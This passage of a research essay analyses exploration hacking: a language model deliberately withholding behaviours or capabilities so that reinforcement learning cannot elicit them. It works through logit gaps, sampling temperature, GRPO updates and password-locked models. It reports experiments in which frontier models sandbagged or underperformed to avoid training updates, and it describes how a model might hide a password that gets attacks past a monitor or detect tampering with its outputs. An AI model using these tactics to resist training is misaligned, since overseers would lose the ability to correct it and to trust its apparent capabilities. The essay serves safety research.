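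The penalty is small and does little to bring the behaviour back, because it averages over the policy's own outputs, which no longer include the behaviour. With q = 30% and a choice between two tokens, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the withheld token's logit is about 0.12 in magnitude when that token has a probability of 10%. When the probability is one in a billion, it is six million times smaller.

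Averaging over the reference model's outputs instead would penalise suppression much more. The penalty for lowering a behaviour from 30% to one in a billion would be 5.6, and the penalty for removing it completely would be infinite. But this discourages suppression only if the reference model still shows the behaviour. The reference is often a copy of the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and if that copy already suppresses the behaviour, either version of the penalty favours keeping it suppressed.

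### When withholding is easy

A network can therefore represent the necessary probabilities, and common training penalties don't prevent this. Whether a model can deliberately withhold a behaviour this way depends on the task. Shlegeris and Stastny say withholding is easy when the model already knows which actions would earn a high reward, and those actions differ enough from its usual ones that random sampling is unlikely to produce them.

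The secret flaw in the Linux kernel meets both conditions, and so does a password that stops a monitoring model from flagging an attack. Developers might train a model to get attacks past the monitor, hoping that it would reveal the password, but the model can resist this training by never writing the password. This works only if the password is hard to guess. Random guesses would match a four-digit number about once in 10,000 attempts, which is often enough for a large training run to find it. They would match three random words, each from a list of 10,000, about once in a trillion attempts.

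Another of their examples is a test of whether a model can carry out sabotage that requires several steps in separate contexts that share no information. A model that has thought of a workable plan can fail the test by not following the plan.

Even in these cases, the model has to recognise the situation almost every time, which is much harder than producing a large logit gap. Suppose it never shows the behaviour when it recognises the situation, but fails to recognise it in a share f of rollouts and then shows the behaviour with probability r. The overall probability is f · r. If f is one in 10,000 and r is 30%, the behaviour appears about 160 times in 5.3 million rollouts, however large the logit gap is in the others. With the same r, keeping the overall probability below 10⁻⁸ means the model can miss the situation at most about once in 30 million rollouts.

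### Harder cases for the model

A model that is trying to avoid the best action may take it by accident if it doesn't know which action is best, and training would then reinforce that action. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest that the model could use a "low entropy" strategy. If ten approaches to a problem look plausible, it picks one arbitrarily and uses it every time, so neither the model nor the training process learns which is best. This would help a model avoid acquiring a new ability, but not hide one it already has.

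The strategy also requires consistency. If the model tries a different approach in 1% of rollouts, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain one. Developers could also train several models together and teach all of them whatever worked for any of them. If ten models each picked one of ten approaches at random, there would be a 65% chance that at least one had picked the best.

Withholding is also harder when good actions resemble bad ones. A program that fails one test may differ by a single character from one that passes them all, so a random draw could correct a deliberate mistake. Training that reinforces a mediocre action may also make a similar but better action more probable, so the model might have to avoid both.

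To suppress a behaviour that can take many forms, a model must recognise all of them. If there are a million equally probable forms, each must have a probability below 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the total below 10⁻⁸. At T = 1, this raises the necessary gap only from about 18 to 32, but some of the forms may be new to the model.

Long reasoning also makes it harder for a model to suppress a behaviour on purpose. The model has no memory of earlier rollouts, so it must work out its plan again each time. Random sampling can't interrupt a plan made within a single forward pass (the computation that produces one set of logits), but it can affect a plan the model writes out as text. Suppose the reasoning has 20 points at which it could turn towards the withheld solution, each with a probability of 0.1%. At least one such turn would occur in about 2% of rollouts at T = 1 and 46% at T = 2.

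Shlegeris and Stastny are highly uncertain how hard it will be overall to prevent models from underperforming. They are pessimistic about getting a model to reveal a secret password, but less worried about models that try to avoid acquiring abilities. They expect exploration hacking to become much harder to counter if future models reason in internal activations instead of text.

### Could a few slips undo the suppression?

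Greenblatt suggests that reinforcing one withheld behaviour might bring out others, which training could then reinforce too. Even rare mistakes by the model might therefore be enough to remove exploration hacking. To prevent this, the model would have to show some withheld behaviours but never others, and keep reinforcement of the first group from bringing out the rest. Greenblatt thinks this might be difficult to keep up.

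Training several models together would make deliberate suppression even harder. The models would all have to suppress exactly the same behaviours, and they would have to converge on a new common set after any update that weakened the suppression.

How far a cascade spreads depends partly on how deeply the policy suppresses the other behaviours. Suppose one update raises the logits of all the withheld tokens by 2.3, which makes each about ten times as likely. A behaviour that rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ would appear about five times in 5.3 million rollouts, but one that rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ would almost certainly still not appear. A cascade could spread to deeply suppressed behaviours only if an update changed whatever makes the model withhold them all.

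Shlegeris and Stastny describe this as the difference between a global decision about whether to underperform and a local decision about a particular type of input. They hope that training on good examples changes the global decision, but worry that the model will only learn to make exceptions for inputs that resemble the examples. A model could even deliberately look for such inputs and underperform on all others. It would have to do this consistently and within a single forward pass, which they think would be difficult in some cases.

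Commenters on Greenblatt's post debated whether these methods would work on models with superhuman abilities. One objected that human examples can't reveal abilities beyond the human level, and might teach a model to hide those abilities by imitating humans. The reply was that, to withhold a behaviour safely, a model would still need to be extremely confident that humans couldn't have found it.

The commenter asked why the model would need so much confidence. They argued that withholding a behaviour could be a worthwhile gamble if there is only a 5% chance that humans have found it, and showing it would lead training to change the model's values. The reply was that this holds for a single behaviour but not for many. If each withheld behaviour has an independent 5% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 51% for 14 behaviours and over 99% for 100. However, exposing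 one behaviour reveals the others only if the cascade happens.

Greenblatt's own evidence is mixed. He and his colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of good performance usually removed the underperformance, even on inputs unlike the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also removed it with a reasonable amount of data, but too slowly to suggest a rapid cascade.

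In another experiment, the team trained the model on a few demonstrations that were better than its deliberately poor answers but worse than its best. If this had removed the suppression generally, the model should have done better than it would after training on many such demonstrations. Greenblatt reports that any such effect was small and inconsistent. He also doubts that the models understood they were underperforming, so a model that understood this might respond differently.

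### Control over output rates

To withhold a behaviour, a model needs some control over how often it produces that behaviour. Several studies suggest that this control is poor. According to the review of earlier work in *String Seed of Thought* (2025), language models often can't sample answers from a given probability distribution even when they can describe it accurately. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem and finds that it persists in larger or more advanced models, such as Gemini-3.0-Pro.

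In *Failure to Mix* (2025), researchers asked models to return 0, 1 or 2 with stated probabilities. When the 40% target for 1 made it the most likely option, models returned 1 nearly 100% of the time. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) finds that some newer models can keep an action to a very low rate when asked.

These failures are weak evidence against the third premise, because a withholding model only has to avoid the behaviour nearly always, rather than produce it at a precise rate. A tendency to always give the most likely option would help with that. Withholding is difficult mainly because the model must recognise the right situations and act on its plan in each one.

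### The 2026 audit of frontier models

Jang and colleagues tested whether frontier models would do this without special training. They divide exploration hacking into five steps. The model must know that it is in training, tend to think strategically about it, be able to find a workable strategy, act on that strategy and keep doing so as training changes the model. They focused on the middle three steps because they didn't train the models.

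The first set of tests varied how much help the model got from the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. The fullest version told the model that it was in reinforcement learning, encouraged strategic thinking and gave an explicit way to underperform. The minimal version said only that the model was in training. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each response and its reasoning and classified the motive. Underperforming counted as exploration hacking if the motive was to avoid a training update, and as sandbagging if it was to conceal a capability or avoid giving dangerous information.

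One task used questions about biology and virology that can reveal dangerous knowledge. The prompt told the models that showing high capability would lead to shutdown or retraining. With minimal help, most models answered honestly, refused or gave wrong answers for safety reasons. With full help, accuracy was about 58 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in a version that didn't mention training. The judge classified most models that underperformed as still sandbagging, but wrong answers given for safety reasons keep correct answers out of the training data just as well.

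The second task was to assess different versions of a classifier for harmful content. The prompt gave the models the persona of someone who sees AI safety measures as an obstacle to progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro showed substantial exploration hacking when the prompt gave them partial or full help. With minimal help, exploration hacking was rare in every model.

Jang and colleagues then placed the information in files that models could find while working on virology questions, and kept the system prompt neutral. They ran each of 12 models 20 times with each amount of information. The judge found exploration hacking in 56 of 240 responses (23.3%) with full information, 45 (18.8%) with partial information and 43 (17.9%) with minimal information. This decline could be due to chance. The rates were somewhat higher than when the system prompt supplied the same information.

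Many models read the files and thought about how training would affect them, but then answered normally. Jang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was acting on a strategy, not devising one. This matters for the third premise because a model that would otherwise always show a behaviour must withhold it about 99.999999% of the time to have a 95% chance of keeping it out of 5.3 million rollouts. A rate of 23% shows that some models will underperform when the context encourages it, but it is far below that level. In the team's experiments, models resisted sustained reinforcement learning only after being fine-tuned to do so. The models named here date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may act on such plans more consistently.

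### Can a model tell that its sampling has changed?

A policy doesn't need to detect the temperature if it always keeps a large enough logit gap. With a gap of 41.4, the withheld token's odds stay below one in a billion at every temperature up to 2. A policy with a smaller gap could benefit from detecting a high temperature, for instance by switching to a simple answer that avoids the behaviour. Temperature is applied after the model computes its logits, so the model can detect it only from tokens already drawn, and has no evidence of it at the first token of an output.

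Later tokens contain plenty of information about the sampling temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) estimates the temperature by finding the value of T that best explains a text. At that value, the logits of the text's tokens add up to their expected total under sampling at T. The paper tests this method on 200-token texts from small and medium-sized models, at temperatures from near 0 to 2.4. For most models the estimates were close to the true temperature, though less accurate at both extremes. At very low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so no method could distinguish them.

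G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found activations inside models that track how surprising the latest token was, meaning how low a probability the model had given it. The average surprise equals the entropy of the model's prediction at T = 1 and is larger at higher temperatures. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, the average surprise is 0.33 nats at T = 1 and 0.65 nats at T = 2.

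A more surprising token also made the model's next prediction more uncertain. When G. and Lindsey shifted the activations towards those associated with high surprise, uncertainty rose, which suggests that the model uses this signal. High-temperature sampling picks surprising tokens more often, so it may flatten later probabilities as well as the current ones. If this also shrinks a withheld token's gap, the token would appear more often than the formula predicts. The experiments measured only overall uncertainty, so they don't show whether this happens to a token that a model is deliberately suppressing.

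Models are much worse at reporting their temperature. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature. It first denied having one, but in a later test it appeared to estimate it correctly after writing a sentence about elephants. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated this with four newer models and varied the kind of sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They did no better than chance, and no better than when they judged other models' sentences.

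A single sentence may be too short to reveal the temperature it was sampled at. In an informal experiment, a forum user named Lovre had GPT-4 write 200 stories at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 and then guess the temperature of each. The guesses correlated with the true values at about 0.62. In 73% of pairs, GPT-4 gave the higher guess to the story with the higher temperature. Lovre left out temperatures above 1.5 because the stories quickly became incoherent, which would have made them too easy to identify.

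Developers can also change an output by inserting text, as when they force a token and let the model continue. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice this. They asked simple preference questions, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the option it normally rejected. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on its position, and never flagged its own text. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

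Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a position inserted into its reasoning 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it didn't detect the insertion. A withholding policy that returned to its usual answer in the same way could defeat an attempt to force the first token of a behaviour. A single forced token would give the model less evidence of tampering than the passages inserted in these tests, but also less of a push towards the behaviour.

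## What sampling settings change when the model is not resisting

Most experiments on sampling during reinforcement learning use models that have no reason to withhold solutions, so they provide a baseline. If changing the temperature doesn't help these models learn solutions that they almost never produce, it is unlikely to help much with a model that avoids such solutions on purpose.

Cooperative models are an imperfect comparison because they usually fail for lack of a skill, whereas a model that withholds a behaviour can already produce it and may be only one token away from doing so. Changing only the decoding settings altered how often open models from 2023 refused requests. Angell and colleagues more recently found that repeated sampling at temperature 1 still draws some harmful answers from newer models.

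Training can make a model solve the same problems more reliably, or it can make new problems solvable. Researchers tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If pass@1 rises and pass@256 doesn't, the model mostly succeeds more often on problems it could already solve. But a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it, so a problem that seems newly solved may only have gone from a 0.3% success rate to 3%.

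### Training at one temperature

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on competition mathematics using GRPO with groups of eight rollouts. They compared three fixed temperatures with a method that learns to choose the temperature.

| Training temperature | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B pass@8 | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
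| No training | 13.2% | 49.9% | 22.4% | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Learned, 0.6 to 1.5 | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

The accuracy figures are averages over six benchmarks and the pass@8 figures are averages over three. Training at a fixed temperature raised accuracy by roughly 15 to 17 points, but the choice of temperature changed it by at most 2. The larger model's pass@8 hardly depended on the fixed temperature. Each model also used its own temperature during the test, so the differences come partly from how the test sampled answers.

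In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing every model at temperature 1. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 200 steps. Its pass@8 rose from 57.8% before training to 60.8% after training at temperature 0.9, 61.1% at 1.2 and 62.1% at 1.5. Accuracy was between 41.6% and 42.6% at all three temperatures. Raising the temperature gradually from 0.9 to 1.5 during training gave slightly better accuracy, 42.8%, but the lowest pass@8 of any trained model, 59.7%.

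### Several temperatures for one prompt

Rollouts in the same group can use different temperatures. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with eight rollouts per prompt. With a single temperature, training worked well only up to about 1.4. A mixture of temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 matched the fastest-improving single temperature at first and surpassed it after 95 steps.

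They then combined a temperature of 1.0 with four much higher ones. When the four higher temperatures were between 1.8 and 2.1, the model reached about 56%, the same as with the best single temperature. When they were between 2.8 and 3.1, it still reached 51%. Developers could therefore add rollouts sampled at very high temperatures to a group without ruining the run. This doesn't show that the model learned anything from those rollouts. They may mostly have failed, so that the model learned mainly from the rollouts at temperature 1.

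Zhuang and colleagues also varied the temperature within each rollout, using a higher value where the model's entropy was high and a lower one elsewhere. They compared this with training by DAPO, the GRPO variant, at a single temperature:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 pass@256 | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 18.0% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
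| Temperature 1.2 | 17.5% | 57.4% | 10.6% | 53.3% |
| Temperature set by entropy | 23.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 40.5% |

On the 2024 problems, training at a single temperature nearly doubled accuracy but left pass@256 almost unchanged. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 is less than one problem on either test. Setting the temperature by entropy gave the best accuracy on both tests, but on the 2025 problems it lowered pass@256 below that of the untrained model. This method would do little to produce the single-fork behaviour, because the entropy there is close to zero and the program would choose the lower temperature.

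However, in a separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a fixed temperature of 1.2 gave a higher pass@128 than 1.0, and mixing the two temperatures gave a higher score than either alone. Higher temperatures can therefore increase the number of problems a model solves within 128 attempts, although these solutions are far more likely than a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

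### Letting training choose the temperature

Dang and colleagues' method chooses among ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. After each batch, it computes how probable every rollout would have been at each temperature. It then favours temperatures that make successful rollouts more probable and avoids those that make failed ones more probable. Accuracy rose to 44.5% and pass@8 to 63.8%, each about 2 points higher than with the best fixed temperature.

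The method relies on a mathematical result about finished rollouts. Let S be the sum of the log-probabilities of a rollout's tokens at temperature 1. At temperature T, the log-probability of the whole rollout is

ln P = S/T − A(1/T)

where A is the sum of the logarithms of the normalising constants. The second derivative of A is a variance, so it can't be negative, and ln P is therefore a concave function of 1/T. As the temperature rises, the probability of a rollout normally climbs to a single peak and then falls. A rollout made up entirely of top-ranked tokens has no such peak, because any heat makes it less probable.

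For the single-fork behaviour with the 500-token continuation from the earlier example, the probability of the complete behaviour peaks at a temperature of about 1.67. The behaviour then appears about once in 460,000 rollouts, roughly 230 times as often as at temperature 1. Raising the temperature further harms the continuation more than it helps at the fork.

But the method couldn't find this peak for a behaviour that had never appeared, because it evaluates temperatures using only existing rollouts. If those rollouts all show the model's ordinary approach, the method selects the temperature that suits that approach.

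Zhou and colleagues' method has the same limitation but controls the temperature more finely. Before each token, a small added network uses the model's internal state to determine whether the temperature should change and, if so, to what value. Training rewards these choices along with the tokens. The network learned to use high temperatures around words such as "assume" and "consider" and lower ones during calculations. In principle, it could learn to raise the temperature only where the rare token is needed, but only after some rollouts had succeeded by taking that token.

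In the table above, learning the temperature raised the larger model's pass@8 by about 5 points over fixed temperatures. This gain comes from a small number of problems. Compared with the best alternative on each benchmark, the learned temperature solved one more of 30 problems, two more of 40 and four more of 500. The advantage of learning the temperature also varies between studies. When Zhou and colleagues ran Dang and colleagues' method on their own two models, it was slightly less accurate than a fixed temperature of 1.2.

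### Whether training finds solutions that the base model lacks

These small changes in pass@k are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model, the version before this training, lacks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it generally doesn't. They found that the base model could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training often narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, added new ways of reasoning.

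Wu and colleagues' counts mostly support this view but include some real gains. One model gained 48 questions and lost 175. In January 2026 they changed the subtitle of *The Invisible Leash?* from why such training "may not" escape its origin to why it "may or may not". They also found that some trained models became more uncertain about individual tokens while their final answers became less varied, so more randomness in the wording doesn't guarantee more variety in what the model does.

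Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses one token, v, and derive the average change in its logit from one update:

Δz(v) = η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)]

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and the sum runs over all other tokens u. Because of the factor π(v) at the front, the probability of a token that starts near zero hardly changes on average, however good the token is. Early in training, the policy therefore strengthens the good tokens that it already samples, and the range of solutions can shrink. Once those tokens approach a probability of 100%, the factor 1 − π(v) slows their growth. A better but rarer token can then overtake them if the program eventually samples it.

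On this account, longer training helps by giving rare tokens more time to appear. This fits premise 4, because the better token becomes more likely only after a rollout contains it. It also implies that a strategic policy can avoid sampling the token throughout a long run if it keeps the token's probability low enough.

Yao and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that learns only from rollouts with a negative advantage. Lowering the probability of a failed choice raises that of the alternatives, so the policy keeps more variety. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 20 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 within 256 attempts, compared with 14 for both the base model and ordinary GRPO. On the 2024 problems, both versions of GRPO solved 22, two more than the base model.

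Punishing failures can gradually narrow the logit gaps at the eight-step behaviour's forks, but it would have practically no effect on a single suppressed token. In the simplified policy with two tokens, one update that punishes the more likely token narrows the gap by 2 · η · |A| · p, where p is the probability of the rarer one. At each of the eight forks, where the split is 90% to 10%, the gap shrinks by 0.2 · η · |A|. At the single fork, where p is 10⁻⁸, it shrinks ten million times less.

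The newest replies date from the summer of 2026. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five small models on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, but individual results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME problems, while a Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on an easier benchmark.

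Cai and colleagues then added help from a teacher model. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems that each model could barely solve or just failed to solve. The teacher wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the model trained on them directly before reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average. Across the five models, the base models failed a problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

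Some of this gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of the easier benchmark's 500 problems on the first attempt, although the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 71.1% on 500 mathematics problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Still, a few outside examples improved results far more than ordinary training did, as expected from premise 4. For a withheld behaviour, the teacher would have to be able to produce the behaviour or something close to it.

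*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and finds that training causes the losses on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The trained model settles on one approach and stops producing the rarer ones that sometimes worked. The paper proposes a way to prevent this loss but states that the method doesn't discover solutions absent from the base model.

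The dispute is about solutions that do or don't appear within a few hundred, or at most a few thousand, attempts. Even the more optimistic results don't show reinforcement learning teaching a model a behaviour with a probability near 10⁻⁸ without outside help.

### Keeping useful rare tokens and removing noise

A training method can try to protect only the useful rare tokens instead of making every rare token more common. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO gradually eliminates low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which can start a new line of reasoning.

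An entropy bonus, the usual remedy, made the problem worse. It also raised the probability of words such as "cost" and "fine" where they made no sense. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.6% to 23.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 57.4% to 50.4% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Huang and colleagues noticed that useful rare words usually had a higher probability than irrelevant ones. Their method makes a filtered copy of the policy's next-token probabilities, dropping every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability. It then selects tokens in failed rollouts that survive the filter and are among the least probable 0.5% or 1% of all tokens in the batch. At those positions, a penalty discourages the policy from dropping anything the filtered copy keeps. Accuracy reached 52.5% for the larger model and 60.2% for the smaller one, but training collapsed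 without the filter.

A threshold of 2% corresponds to a logit gap of 3.9. The method would protect the forks of the eight-step behaviour, where the rarer token has 11% of the top token's probability, but it would treat a withheld token with a gap of 18 as noise. The filtered copy comes from the policy, so it also leaves out whatever the policy suppresses. The useful words and the withheld token both count as "low-probability", but their probabilities differ by a factor of at least a million.

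### What one lucky rollout does

If a rare behaviour does appear and earns the only reward in its group, the earlier calculation for 16 rollouts extends to any group size G. The mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the successful rollout's advantage is

A = (1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

and each failed rollout gets −1/√(G − 1).

| Rollouts in the group | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure | Success's advantage divided by G |
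|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 3.9 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 7.9 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

A larger group increases the advantage of a success, but GRPO averages over the group, so the success has less weight in the update. The main benefit of a larger group is that it is more likely to contain at least one success.

In Yao and colleagues' simplified policy, drawing a token with probability π and advantage A raises its logit by η · A · (1 − π). One success therefore raises a rare token's logit by almost the full η · A, but barely changes the logit of a token that already had a probability of 99.99%. The average change in a rare token's logit is tiny only because the program so seldom draws that token.

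For training to keep reinforcing a behaviour, the behaviour must reappear before later updates erase the gain from its first success. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step, or 51,200 in 100 steps. A behaviour that could occur under any prompt would need a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per rollout to have a 63% chance of reappearing in those 100 steps. If its probability began at 10⁻⁶, the update from the first success would have to make it 20 times as likely, which means raising the fork token's logit by 3. After a smaller increase, the behaviour would probably not reappear in time.

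### How clipping and sampler correction shrink the update

GRPO's clipping rule can prevent such a large increase. It uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the rollouts were generated. With a common setting, GRPO stops pushing up a token from a successful rollout once this ratio exceeds 1.2. A token that starts at 90% can never reach that limit, but one that starts at 10⁻⁶ reaches it at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. If each batch could raise the token's probability only by this factor, a 20-fold increase would take 17 batches, and each would need its own successful rollout containing the token.

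The limit matters only when developers make several updates from the same rollouts. At the first update the ratio is 1, so the limit does not prevent a single large step. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, which would reduce the 17 batches to 13. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 10, which would reduce them to two.

Changing the temperature creates a further difficulty, because the rollouts no longer come from the policy at temperature 1. At T = 2, the single-fork token's probability is 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. The effect of a success then depends on which probabilities the program uses to compute the update:

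| Method of computing the update | Relative push on the fork token's logit |
|---|---|
| Treat the token as if the program had drawn it at T = 1 | 1 |
| Compute its probability at T = 2, as in sampling | 1/2 |
| Weight it by its probability at T = 1 divided by that at T = 2 | 1/10,000 |

The weighting in the last row is importance sampling, which on average corrects exactly for the altered sampler. In 100,000 rollouts at T = 2, the token comes up about ten times, and ten weights of 10⁻⁴ add up to 0.001. At T = 1, the expected number of appearances in the same number of rollouts is also 0.001. The correction cancels the average benefit of the higher temperature, leaving many tiny pushes instead of one rare large one.

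Computing the update at the sampling temperature keeps most of the benefit. Because the same logits determine the probabilities at every temperature, an update that makes the fork token more likely at T = 2 also makes it more likely at T = 1. Zhou and colleagues compute their updates this way. Zhuang and colleagues compared this method with computing every update at one base temperature, regardless of the temperature used to sample each token. Matching the sampling temperature gave better results and more stable training, especially early in the run.

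## Reinforcement learning against models trained to underperform

The models in the previous experiments mostly failed because they lacked skill. To test reinforcement learning on an ability that a model has but withholds, researchers fine-tune a capable model to underperform on chosen tasks, then reward it for doing well on them. They know the model has the ability, and in some designs it still performs well when the prompt contains a particular cue.

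### Password-locked models

The password experiments mentioned earlier were an early version of this test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one when it didn't. For programming, the locked model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one about 1 billion. The team then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

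One method was 50 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model answered 640 problems once each, and the team fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining bugs. It worked less well on competition mathematics, where the weak model was very rarely right.

The number of correct answers per round explains the difference. If the model is right 5% of the time, a round produces about 32 correct answers, which is half of the next training set. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, a round has only a 6% chance of producing one, and all 50 rounds produce about three in total. If the probability of a correct answer is 10⁻⁸, the whole run would almost certainly produce none.

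Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their design made recovery easier. They had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so reinforcement learning could improve on even its poor answers. This might not be possible with a model whose ability is hidden for other reasons.

For another lock, they removed this help by training the model to draw every token from one fixed distribution whenever the password was missing. They sampled each token's logit in that distribution from a standard normal distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even the most probable token would have a probability of only about 0.05%, so no 100-token program could have a probability much above 10⁻³³⁰. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability, as premise 4 predicts, with one exception. A model with this lock scored above chance after a single round of training with graded rewards, which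 the team called very surprising and suspected was a side effect of fine-tuning.

Training a model to give every token the same probability was a much less effective way to hide its ability. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. If a trace of the ability makes the correct token's logit slightly higher than the others, greedy decoding picks that token every time. For example, a lead of 0.1 over 100,000 otherwise equal tokens gives the correct token a probability of about 0.001% at T = 1. A correct 100-token answer would then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹⁶ in ordinary sampling and 100% with greedy decoding.

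In that case, lowering the temperature produces a behaviour that no realistic number of rollouts at the original temperature would. This works only because the correct token is the most likely one at every step. It wouldn't work on a policy that makes a plausible wrong answer more likely than the correct one.

### Two ways to answer badly

In *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, Braun, Jang and colleagues (2025) built locked models whose answers looked more like genuine attempts. They used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology.

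They trained two kinds of locked model with GRPO. They rewarded the always-wrong model for choosing any incorrect option and the shortest-answer model for choosing the shortest option, whatever the question. A judge model also rewarded both for writing reasoning that fitted their strategy. They then ran GRPO again, this time rewarding correct answers.

Jang and colleagues, largely the same team, include these experiments in their 2026 paper. They report that with groups of four rollouts, the always-wrong model's accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%, while the shortest-answer model stayed at about 25%, the level expected from guessing. This happened even when the shortest-answer model followed its rule only 80% of the time and the always-wrong model followed its rule 95% of the time. With groups of eight, accuracy generally recovered faster. Most shortest-answer runs still stayed near 25% for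 a long time, but one moved away from that level after about 500 steps.

The always-wrong model's starting accuracy of 25% is puzzling, because a model that picks a wrong option 95% of the time should be right only 5% of the time. But even 5% accuracy gives GRPO plenty to reinforce, since a group of four answers would include at least one correct answer 19% of the time, and a group of eight would 34% of the time.

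### Why choosing the shortest answer worked

Jang and colleagues attribute the result to uniform rewards. If a model always picks the shortest option, every rollout for a question earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the rewards. Such a model is right on about a quarter of the questions. A model that guessed at random would also be right 25% of the time, but 68% of its groups of four rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers.

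The shortest-answer model therefore shows that a policy can resist GRPO even when correct answers appear often in its rollouts, so Premise 2 doesn't describe this kind of resistance.

Uniform rewards are probably not the whole explanation, though. The always-wrong model chooses among three wrong options, but they all earn zero. If it answers correctly 5% of the time, about 81% of its groups of four have uniform rewards. If the shortest-answer model breaks its rule 20% of the time and then picks one of the other options at random, the figure is about 67%. By this estimate, the shortest-answer model gave GRPO more mixed groups than the always-wrong model, yet it was the one that resisted. The estimate assumes that slips are independent, and the shortest-answer model's groups would be more uniform if it misjudged the same question in the same way every time.

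Braun and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that the always-wrong strategy requires the model to recognise the correct answer first. They reproduce a response in which the reasoning identifies option A as correct and then selects D, but the final answer is A. When a slip like this earns a reward, the update reinforces reasoning that already contains the relevant biology, so the model becomes more likely to give the answer it has worked out when it next reasons this way.

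The shortest-answer model only compares the lengths of the answers. If it misjudges a length and picks the right answer, it does so by luck, and making that mistake more likely doesn't improve its accuracy on other questions. It withholds its biological knowledge, and rollouts that use this knowledge could be far rarer than rollouts that give the correct letter. Neither paper reports how often the model reasoned about the biology, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the resistance came from uniform rewards and how much from the rarity of that reasoning.

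### Underperforming at programming

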